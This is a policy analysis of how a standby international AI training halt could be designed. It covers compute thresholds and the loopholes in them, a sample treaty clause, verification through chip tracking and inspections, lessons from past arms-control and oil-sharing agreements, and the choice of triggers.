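Reinforcement learning, the training on graded tasks that follows pretraining, can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If a halt counted only pretraining, developers would have good reason to shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

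The European and Californian laws count later training towards the total. MIRI's draft gives it a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but applies that limit to each run. A developer could propose several runs on the same model, each just below the limit. The inspectors could refuse, since they have to approve any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but it would be simpler to apply the limit to the runs' combined compute.

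A developer can also move part of the computation outside the training run by having an existing model write the training data. Suppose a model with a trillion weights writes a trillion fragments of text. Using a model takes about two operations per weight for each fragment, so writing the text takes about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training a new model with 100 billion weights on that text takes another 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, by the rule of six operations given earlier. The whole project uses 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the training run alone is below the ban's threshold. The EU's rules address this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data.

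Heavy computing at the time of use is harder to deal with. A company can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best result. Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither is training under any of these definitions. MIRI's definition of frontier methods expressly excludes techniques such as prompting for the same reason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better use of computing during use could endanger the agreement, and that once a model is dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

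A cap on the computing used to run AI would be imprecise, because the same amount could answer questions for millions of customers or run a single project to design a better AI. Drafters would have to distinguish these uses by purpose.

A cap on the size of training runs would also leave some research unaffected. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that some advances take very few operations to develop. Better ways of dividing work among chips, for example, may not require training a whole model, although testing them takes many chips at once. A limit on the number of chips available for experiments might affect such work.

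### Testing what the model can do

Defining the banned training by what a model can do would avoid most of these problems if the tests were good enough. Developers can test saved copies of a model during training, and a model that had become dangerous would fall under the ban however little computation its training had used.

The tests are not yet reliable enough to mark a legal boundary. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers phrase a question can significantly alter the results, and that the British government's AI institute does not think its tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer questions about biology correctly and still be unable to help a beginner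 make a weapon. Even a failure is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could and nobody trains it further.

The tests also become less informative as models improve. METR reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Tests may still help decide when to activate the halt, but an inspector who has to rule on thousands of training runs needs a simpler criterion.

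Pretraining loss may be a useful compromise, because developers can measure it throughout the main run. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common measure for AI companies. In Kaplan's summary, each company would promise not to train a model below a given loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

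But loss does not predict what reinforcement learning will add, as the two OpenAI models show. Kaplan counts this among three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Governments would also need a shared test text that no developer had seen, and a developer could game the test. If the test consisted of computer code, a company could leave most code out of the main training run to keep the model's loss above the limit, then teach the model to program later. Loss is better suited to helping a technical body decide when a compute threshold is outdated.

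### Defining training by its purpose

A purpose definition classifies work by what it is for, so in principle it can cover methods not yet invented. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt one for rules limiting how much computation companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that would slow progress substantially if governments restricted the activities it covers, that companies could not evade by relabeling their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way.

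Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but Westover and Sheffield exclude some activities, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, so that companies can put their remaining computation to good use. They would rather count a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up progress. They also treat work that needs little computation as negligible. This keeps the rules simple, but the assumption is questionable if such work can produce important algorithms.

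Small changes in wording can also alter what a purpose definition covers. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out a recommendation that the state should have power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a scenario in which an AI model can design its successor "without human input". If a law used those words, a company could have one engineer approve the model's plans and argue that the cap did not apply.

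### How other treaties kept their definitions current

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or farming, and has it in a type and quantity that fit that use. Separate lists, called schedules, set out which chemicals members must declare and inspectors may check.

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Novichoks were not on the schedules, but using one as a weapon was already illegal because the treaty also defines chemical weapons by their purpose. In November 2019 members agreed to add Novichoks, the first change to the schedules in the treaty's history, and it took effect in June 2020. A compute threshold has no purpose definition to cover what it misses while members agree on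 an update. In the 27 months between the attack and the new schedules, sixfold annual progress would make a training run of any given size more than 50 times as effective.

The chemical definition works partly because someone with tonnes of nerve agent has no innocent explanation. An AI company can always say that it is training a new model for its customers, and that may well be true. A halt should therefore define purpose by the result of the work, such as making a general-purpose model more capable, rather than by the developer's intentions.

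Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratification. An adjustment needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, and it binds every member six months after formal notice. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which is slower and binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1987 industrialised countries promised to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete phase-out by 1996.

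A halt could use the same division, with a quick procedure for changing the compute threshold and a slow one for extending the agreement to a new kind of activity. The quick procedure would have to be faster, since a threshold would become outdated by a factor of about 2.4 during even the six-month wait. Governments might also be less willing to accept quick changes, because a company that has to stop training has nothing comparable to the substitutes that manufacturers of ozone-destroying chemicals were developing to sell.

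The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how designers respond to a fixed number. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, defined as warships above 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Navies then built cruisers at or close to both limits. Aircraft carriers counted towards a national total only if they exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan planned a smaller one, the *Ryujo*. The London treaty of 1930 closed that loophole by counting carriers of any size. Japan then built the *Mogami*-class cruisers with guns that met the new limits, and fitted larger guns after it left the treaty system.

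AI developers could likewise plan runs of 9.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or train a model within the limit and improve it later. The Washington treaty also named the ships that members had to scrap, which was practical because a navy needs years to build a battleship. A list of AI companies would be much easier to get around, since researchers can leave one company and start another within weeks.

### A sample clause

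The clause below defines training by its purpose, as the chemical treaty does for weapons, and allows quick adjustments, as the Montreal Protocol does. It counts computation cumulatively to prevent the kind of design the naval treaties encouraged. Research that needs little computation would require a separate article.

The proposed article would prevent any increase in the abilities of the most capable general-purpose AI while the halt is active, and the parties would interpret its terms in light of that purpose. It would cover any computation that changes the weights of a general-purpose AI model whose total computation exceeds a limit, set at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in an illustrative annex dated 1 March 2027. Models that exceeded the limit before activation could receive up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training in total. The parties would count either the operations performed or their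 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A model's total would include all its earlier training, the training of any model from which it derives, and the computation that other models use to produce its training data. No party could let a developer divide or rename work to stay below the limit or the allowance. From entry into force, a technical body would publish a new annex every three months, with its evidence. Lower figures would bind all parties after 14 days unless the United States and China both objected, while higher figures would need both countries' approval. If the body missed a deadline or the two countries blocked the new annex, the limit and the allowance would continue to fall at the current annex's default rate, here division by six each year. The limit could not fall below a floor, here 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At least six months before the technical body expected the limit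 to reach that floor, the parties would meet to agree on further restrictions on chips and research.

With these figures, the limit would fall by about 36 per cent every three months and reach the floor in the autumn of 2029. The floor is necessary because a ban on runs that inspectors cannot find would mainly restrain the countries that obeyed it. By the time the limit reached the floor, the parties would need tighter controls on chips or research, and paragraph 7 requires them to start negotiating before the limit stops being useful.

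Paragraph 5 makes it easier to lower the limit than to raise it, because setting it too low delays useful work, while setting it too high may permit a model that nobody can take back. The United States or China might refuse to let the technical body tighten the limit over its objection, and the MIRI draft gives each of them a veto over such changes. If they insisted on a veto here too, paragraph 6 would reduce the harm, because the limit would keep falling at the default rate while they argued.

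## Agreeing on verification before or after entry into force

Under the sample clause, inspectors would have to add up all the computation that went into a model. They would need to know where the chips are, be able to enter the buildings that house them and have a way to check the records they find there. Some of this would take months to arrange and some would take years, so if governments waited for an alarm before starting, most of it would not be ready. But governments cannot settle everything before signing, because engineers are still inventing several of the methods.

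### How long each part takes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long governments would need to design and introduce several dozen verification methods. The table groups the main ones by task.

| Task | What it would establish | Readiness | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and data centres | How much computing power each party admits to having | Needs no new technology | Under 1 year |
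| Tracking new chips | That none go missing between factory and data centre | Factory inspections need no new technology; chips that report their own location need better security | Under 1 year for factories, 2–4 years for location reports |
| Inspecting sites | That the declared chips are there and stay there | Possible now if the host allows it | Visits at once, permanent monitoring of exits within 2 years |
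| Checking what chips compute | That nobody is carrying out a banned training run | Mostly designs and early prototypes | 1–2 years for the simplest methods, up to 6 for the hardest |
| Interviewing staff | Whether the records match what people did | Needs no new technology | Under 1 year |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Whether there are projects that inspectors do not know about | Needs new laws and safe channels | Under 1 year |

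Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume that governments will be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nothing in this year's talks between the United States and China suggests that much determination, so the real times are probably longer.

Owners could register their chips quickly, and inspectors could then count a random sample. The hard part is the millions of chips that companies sold before anyone kept a central record. Registering only new chips would be simpler, and new chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

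New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones when Scher and Thiergart wrote. But the short lead time depends on a competent agency. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the American bureau that enforces chip export rules was struggling in July 2026 with a small budget and outdated technology.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which look much like other industrial buildings. At a declared site, cameras and guards at the exits would show whether any chips were leaving. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar monitoring under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in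 Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes this arrangement and notes that inspectors for AI could be harder to recruit. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Recruiting inspectors with the necessary expertise could take longer than buying the cameras.

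Checking what chips compute is the least developed task. Training and everyday use run on the same chips, so counting chips does not show whether their owner is observing a halt. Inspectors could rerun a small part of a recorded job and see whether the result matched, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart expect that to take one to six years, partly because neither side can easily prove that no supplier has hidden a weakness in the hardware. A simpler method is to arrange chips in small groups with slow connections between them, which would hamper large training runs but not everyday use. Existing equipment could probably do this within one or two years, but the method would fail if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections.

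Interviews and whistleblowers need no engineering, and they can reveal unregistered projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who exposed a secret state project would take a greater risk than a banker who reported fraud. The engineer would need a way to report that their own government could not monitor, and perhaps asylum for their family. Governments would have to pass the necessary laws before anyone had something to report.

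### Why research is harder to check than large runs

Unlike a large training run, developing a research idea may take only a few people and a handful of chips. Scher reports that developers worked out about half of the advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Most people don't own that many chips, but no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

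Two things make secret AI research somewhat easier to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which are easier to notice. Fairly few people can do the work, too. But AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, and once they can do it alone, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but no scientists who might reveal it. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the most difficult problem.

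Scher lists 28 methods for checking research restrictions. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering could start soon. Several employees in different departments could also soon sign statements that no banned work is under way, although a determined government could easily arrange false ones. Most methods that examine what chips are doing need more development. Scher speculates that a legal ban backed by credible punishment would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Even 1 per cent might be enough to produce an important algorithm.

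One of the 28 methods would make secret discoveries less useful. Inspectors, or an AI system working for them, would review the code of every training run on monitored chips for techniques that nobody had used before the halt. A hidden group could still invent a better algorithm, but it could not use the algorithm on the largest clusters without revealing it. Reviewers would need a record of the methods that existed when the halt began. Companies would have to deposit this record during the standby period, perhaps encrypted, because a record compiled after activation could include whatever they had invented since.

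Monitoring researchers also carries a risk that monitoring chips largely avoids. Scher warns that governments could use the power to monitor researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Drafters of a standby agreement could settle interview rights and whistleblower protection early, since both are cheap and relatively mild. They should not make the rest of the halt depend on proof that research has stopped, because nobody knows how to prove that.

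### When earlier treaties settled verification

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention put its inspection rules in an annex much longer than the treaty itself, and completed them before governments signed it in January 1993. A preparatory commission then spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors, who began work within weeks after the treaty entered into force in April 1997. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

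The convention also gives each member the right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, which that member may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right, although international investigators found that Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that members tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. For AI, they suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

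New START also included data exchanges and inspections from the beginning. The United States and Russia had to exchange full lists of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force in 2011, and to update them every six months. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. They could settle these terms fairly quickly because they had been inspecting each other since 1988. Early agreement got the system working quickly, but it did not keep inspections going once relations had broken down. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the exchanges in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired three years later without the inspections having resumed.

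Nuclear safeguards became stricter only after inspectors missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Safeguards are the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting civilian material to weapons. Inspectors originally concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member in apparently good standing, had been running the programme partly in buildings at a site they regularly visited. The agency tightened some procedures under its existing powers. Stronger measures needed new consent, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

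More than 140 countries now apply the protocol, a good result for a voluntary addition. But it took six years to write and much longer to spread, and a country can decline it. Brazil and Egypt have never joined, and Iran, which signed but did not ratify, stopped applying it in 2021. If a halt agreement added access to undeclared sites only later, the countries that inspectors most wanted to visit could decline it in the same way.

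The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. Members negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch violators and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. The talks collapsed that year. Because the ban was already in force, the United States could refuse the protocol without losing any of the treaty's benefits.

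Work on verification can begin before a treaty enters into force, as it did under the nuclear test-ban treaty. Signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 to build a worldwide monitoring network, and most of its 337 planned facilities now operate. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. A halt agreement could fund and staff its own commission from the day of signature, and let it visit sites as well as collect data.

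These cases seem to favour agreeing on verification early, but governments did not choose the timing at random. They completed the chemical convention as the Cold War was ending and Moscow had become much more willing to admit inspectors. They accepted a biological treaty without inspections partly because the United States had already decided that the weapons were of little military use. The better relations or lower stakes that made a treaty possible may also explain how well it worked. Failed negotiations are also missing from this evidence, as they were from the random samples of treaties. The 99 verification arrangements that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, in 33 treaties, all came from successful talks.

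Attitudes to the danger also differ. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority, but said this might change. The history therefore doesn't show that the United States and China would accept an annex like the Chemical Weapons Convention's. It is better evidence that an inspectorate takes years to build and that a party already benefiting from a treaty can refuse later additions.

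### Inspections that reveal too much

The American objection to the biological protocol had two parts, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why the two so often occur together. Rivals seldom limit their weapons, even though both would save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. They find this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War and in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

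Two countries can both want a halt and still find no level of inspection that both accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 30 from secret training and lose 100 if caught. Inspections then need at least a 30 per cent chance of catching it to remove the incentive to cheat. If inspections that good would also expose secrets worth 25, and the halt is worth only 20 to the host, the host will refuse them even if it doesn't intend to cheat. It might accept lighter inspections that exposed secrets worth only 10, but if those had a 15 per cent chance of catching a violation, the other country would refuse.

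An inspector looking for a banned AI training run might see the weights of a valuable model, the code that produced it or the work of a military customer. The Belfer Center's seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that monitoring information can reveal targets. A precise inventory of data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

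How severe the conflict is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that inspectors have to look more closely when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that a close look reveals more when the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. AI has both problems, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It is more optimistic about an agreement limited to superintelligence, suggesting that governments could manage with an imperfect balance between transparency and security.

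In the example, this raises the value of the halt from 20 to far above the 25 lost in secrets. Leaders who believed that superintelligence could destroy their own country would probably accept that loss, but leaders who see their lead in AI as their best protection would not. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks in November suggest that he holds the latter view. A government might also hold it during the standby period and then come to see superintelligence as a threat to its own country after a serious accident, when it would be late to start training inspectors.

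Governments could also accept the exposure. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. Many companies already keep such records, so this would need no new technology. The article argues that inspections would do the companies little harm, because bribed employees and hackers can already steal most of their secrets.

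That argument is partly convincing. But stealing secrets piecemeal is slower and less certain than reading them with permission, and a government that suspects its companies are leaking may prefer to stop the leaks. Inspectors at known companies would also miss projects elsewhere, so the proposal still relies on counting chips. It is mainly useful to drafters as a fallback, since it describes how to verify a halt that began before better tools were ready.

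### Checks that reveal less

Low-tech precautions can already limit what an inspection exposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests a similar limit for military systems, with inspectors examining only the parts that AI must not control, such as those that direct the use of force.

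Engineers hope to let inspectors confirm a fact about a data centre without seeing the information behind it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a design for doing this.

1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data that passes between the chips.
2. The host keeps the recordings. The inspectors receive only a short digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if the host altered the recording.
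3. Later, the inspectors choose some recordings at random. The host enters them into a sealed computer system with no outside connection.
4. That system checks the fingerprints, reruns the work and reports only what the parties agreed on in advance, for example that the job was permitted.

Because the checks are random, a small number of them can be likely to detect a banned training run. Suppose the run appears in the records as 100 pieces and the inspectors check 3 per cent of everything. The chance that they miss all 100 pieces is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 per cent. This assumes that the recordings cover everything the chips did and that the system recognises a banned piece when it reruns one. If the design worked, it could keep the 30 per cent chance of detection in the earlier example while cutting the exposed secrets from 25 to perhaps 10, and both countries could agree.

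Cankaya wants a system that governments could add to existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would work against a hostile state. In August IFP, an American policy institute, judged that no verification technology for AI computing was mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world were working on it. It concluded that a reliable agreement reached today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres.

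Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reported that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum design for verification, which would use added devices and a separate checking cluster so that neither side had to trust the other's chips. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. So few people are working on verification that this effort has hardly begun.

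False alarms may cause as much trouble as missed violations. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. At 5 million jobs a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce five false alarms daily, and a cheater could pass off a real violation as another malfunction. The parties would need to agree on steps for investigating a mismatch, each revealing a little more than the last, until they could tell whether a fault or deliberate cheating caused it.

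Better technology would also solve only part of Coe and Vaynman's problem. It could hide what a data centre was computing, but inspectors would still have to know where the building was and how many chips it held. A government that feared an attack on its computing sites would have reason to object even if the system protected its code well.

### What to settle first

Most of the work that needs political consent also has a short lead time, so it suits the period before entry into force. The methods for checking computation need little further consent once the parties have accepted the principle, but they will keep changing, so they belong in a technical annex that a standing body can revise.

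| Subject | Settle before entry into force | Leave to the technical annex |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | The duty to declare chips and sites, and a first full list | Which chip models count, and the format of reports |
| Access | Which buildings inspectors may enter, how often and at what notice | Where cameras go and how many chips to sample |
| Inspectors | Visas, legal immunity, and the rights to bring equipment and interview staff | Training and lists of approved equipment |
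| Chip use | The duty to accept an approved method, and what happens if there is none | The methods and the steps for investigating a mismatch |
| Trial inspections | How many, by what date and how to choose the sites | What each trial should test |

The parties also have to decide who inspects. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, two-party agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases, while larger ones used an international organisation's inspectors in almost half. A halt could combine the two, with the United States and China inspecting each other's sites and an international body inspecting everyone else's. Whichever country opens its sites first risks hold-up, so the two should exchange inventories on the same day and open sites in matched stages.

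The annex may still be unfinished at activation, so the agreement needs a default. The simplest is to switch the chips off. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can verify this with cameras or a site visit, because an unplugged chip cannot train anything. If the text required every large cluster without an approved checking method to shut down on activation, both countries would have a strong reason to finish the methods in time. They would also have to exempt hospitals and other essential services, which is easier if companies keep that work in separate buildings.

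Trial inspections can show whether verification methods work while little is at stake. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the US delayed ratifying it, largely because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. During the chemical weapons talks, many governments also tested draft inspection rules at their own factories.

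A trial of AI verification might last two weeks at one declared site in each country, chosen by lot. Inspectors would count chips, install a camera and interview a few employees. The host could plant an error in the inventory to see whether the inspectors found it. IFP proposes a tougher test of the verification technology, in which teams would run real AI work under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated.

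If a host cancels a trial visit, the other party should not treat this as evidence of secret training. Large training runs would still be legal during the standby period, so the host might have nothing to hide, and the cause could be a visa problem or a dispute about the rules. The cancellation does show that the right of access does not yet work, and the host is unlikely to manage a visit during a crisis if it cannot arrange one beforehand.

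How much a missed trial should also raise suspicion depends on how often honest governments miss trials. Suppose the other party starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the host means to obstruct inspections. If an honest host would miss one trial in ten and an obstructive host would miss half, one missed trial raises the suspicion to 56 per cent. A second missed trial, if its cause is unrelated to the first, raises it to 86 per cent. A completed trial lowers the initial suspicion only from 20 to 12 per cent, because an obstructive government can open a declared site while keeping another secret.

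The agreement should therefore require a missed trial visit to be rescheduled within about 30 days, with no penalty if the new visit goes ahead. After a second miss, the other party could suspend its own matching visits. The standing body would also list the site's chips as unverified, so they would have to be switched off when the halt is activated, regardless of which checking method the annex had approved.

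## Choosing what sets off the halt

Inspection rights, chip inventories and a compute threshold do not stop any training until the agreement is activated, so all this preparation depends on the trigger. An automatic trigger activates the halt when a measured event occurs, with no further decision. A discretionary trigger lets the parties decide at the time, and in some agreements a single party can decide alone. A delegated trigger gives the decision to a body the parties name in advance.

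Under any of these designs, training stops only after somebody detects a danger, somebody finds that it meets the agreement's condition for a halt, somebody decides to act, and the decision takes effect. Drafts often merge these steps. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, for example, relies on safety institutes to determine that a model's risk is unacceptable and on states to pause its development, but sets no deadline for either. Weeks could pass between a worrying test and an official finding, and more weeks before the developer stopped, without anyone breaking the treaty.

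Four earlier arrangements divided the steps differently.

| Arrangement | Who detects | Who makes the finding | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil sharing, from 1974 | Governments and oil companies | The agency's staff | Nobody, unless members vote to stop it | Within 15 days of confirmation |
| World Bank pandemic bonds, from 2017 | Health authorities | A modelling firm, from reported figures | Nobody | On payment, after a waiting period |
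| World health emergencies, from 2007 | Governments and World Health Organization staff | The organisation's Director-General, after hearing experts | The Director-General | At once, but only as advice |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran, from 2015 | Nuclear inspectors and governments | The government that complains | Nobody, unless the Security Council votes to keep sanctions off | After 30 days |

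### Voting to start and voting to stop

Two of these arrangements go ahead unless somebody votes to stop them. This default can matter more than the size of the majority required. Suppose the United States and China have one vote each, and in a real emergency each is 60 per cent likely to favour a halt, independently of the other. If the halt starts only when both vote for it, the chance that it starts is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If it starts unless both vote against it, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent.

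The second rule also produces more unnecessary halts, even though each government judges the evidence equally well under both rules. If each government were 20 per cent likely to favour a halt during a false alarm, the chance of an unnecessary halt would be 4 per cent under the first rule and 36 per cent under the second.

The default also determines what happens if a government does nothing. Officials in a crisis may have no instructions, or may not want to be responsible for a decision that could cost companies billions. If a halt needs their vote to start, they can block it by asking for more time.

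### An oil shortage below the threshold

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, a group of oil-importing countries signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. If the group loses 7 per cent of its normal oil supply, or can reasonably expect to, members must cut consumption and share what is left. The agency's staff determine whether this threshold has been met, a committee checks the data, and the governing board meets to review the finding. The measures then go ahead unless a special majority of the board votes within 48 hours to stop, limit or delay them. The process can take up to 23 days from the staff's finding to the start of sharing.

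Somebody has to make the finding that sets off the trigger, so it is not fully automatic. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* describes this as a far-reaching power of the agency's executive director. An official who doubts that sharing oil would help can hesitate over what the group can "reasonably expect", and without a finding the board has nothing to vote on.

The Iranian revolution was the first serious test. Iranian exports to the United States halved between 1978 and 1979 and then almost ended, and Europe lost about 50 million tonnes of oil, according to *Political Economy of World Energy*. The shortage for the group as a whole stayed below 7 per cent. Sweden asked for help under a separate trigger for individual countries, but the agency did not activate it. Frightened buyers outbid one another for available oil, and the price more than doubled even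 though overall supplies were adequate.

The threshold measured missing oil, but panic caused most of the damage. A threshold on AI capability could fail in the same way. If companies heard that a rival was close to the line, they might rush to finish their own runs before a halt began, causing harm before any measurement reached the threshold. A halt agreement therefore needs a rule for the period when an alarm is pending, such as a ban on starting or enlarging runs.

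In June 1980 the executive director sent members a letter, included in a collection of the IEA's documents, about the procedure for making a finding. The procedure apparently still needed explaining more than five years after the agreement. In 1984 the members added a looser method for releasing emergency stocks together without waiting for a 7 per cent shortage. They have done so six times, from the Gulf War of 1991 to this year's war in Iran, according to the encyclopedia entry *International Energy Agency*.

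In January 1991, six days before the bombing of Iraq began, the International Energy Agency's board approved a plan to put 2.5 million barrels of oil a day on the market and let the executive director decide when to start it. He did so as soon as the war started. A similar method would suit an AI halt if governments could see the danger coming, because only the date would be left to decide.

IEA members also used their discretion in this year's disruption, which the agency's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) calls the largest in the history of the oil market. On 11 March all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels. By 15 October they had released about 330 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Discretion let them adjust as the crisis changed. After diesel prices reached record highs, they agreed to give diesel priority,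 according to *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026).

The members could agree unanimously to release oil stocks because high prices hurt nearly all of them and the releases cost them little. In an AI emergency, one of the two main parties might oppose a halt because it believed it was winning. The oil releases are good evidence that leaving the decision to the parties works when they want the same thing, but drafters of a halt cannot assume that they will.

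### Pandemic bonds that paid late

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to insure poor countries against epidemics. Investors received high interest, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions written into the contract. The bonds attracted investors partly because no official could stretch or ignore those conditions.

For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths overall and at least 20 in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people, but very few outside the country. The bonds paid nothing, although a separate cash fund in the same scheme did pay out.

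For a coronavirus, the conditions included that at least twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began and that the number of cases was still growing. Covid-19 met them in the spring of 2020, and the scheme released about $196 million in April. By then, eleven weeks had passed since the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency, and more than 130,000 people had died.

Basis risk is insurers' term for the gap between what a contract measures and the loss it is supposed to cover. The bonds had a lot of it because investors did not want to pay for small outbreaks, and the conditions that excluded small outbreaks also excluded outbreaks at an early stage. A halt agreement would have the same problem if its trigger were, say, an AI incident that killed 100 people in two countries. A government that disliked halts could readily accept that clause. A trigger based on something measured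 before the harm would be more useful but harder to define.

### Leaving the decision to an official

Under international health rules in force since 2007, the Director-General of the WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event has to be extraordinary, threaten other countries and potentially require a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts advises, but the Director-General decides.

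The World Health Organization has sometimes taken months to declare an international emergency. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the declaration came in August, when almost 1,000 people had died. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that officials worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. During the later Congolese outbreak, the organization's expert committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. Even if no single government controls an international body, it may still depend on the goodwill of the governments its decision would upset.

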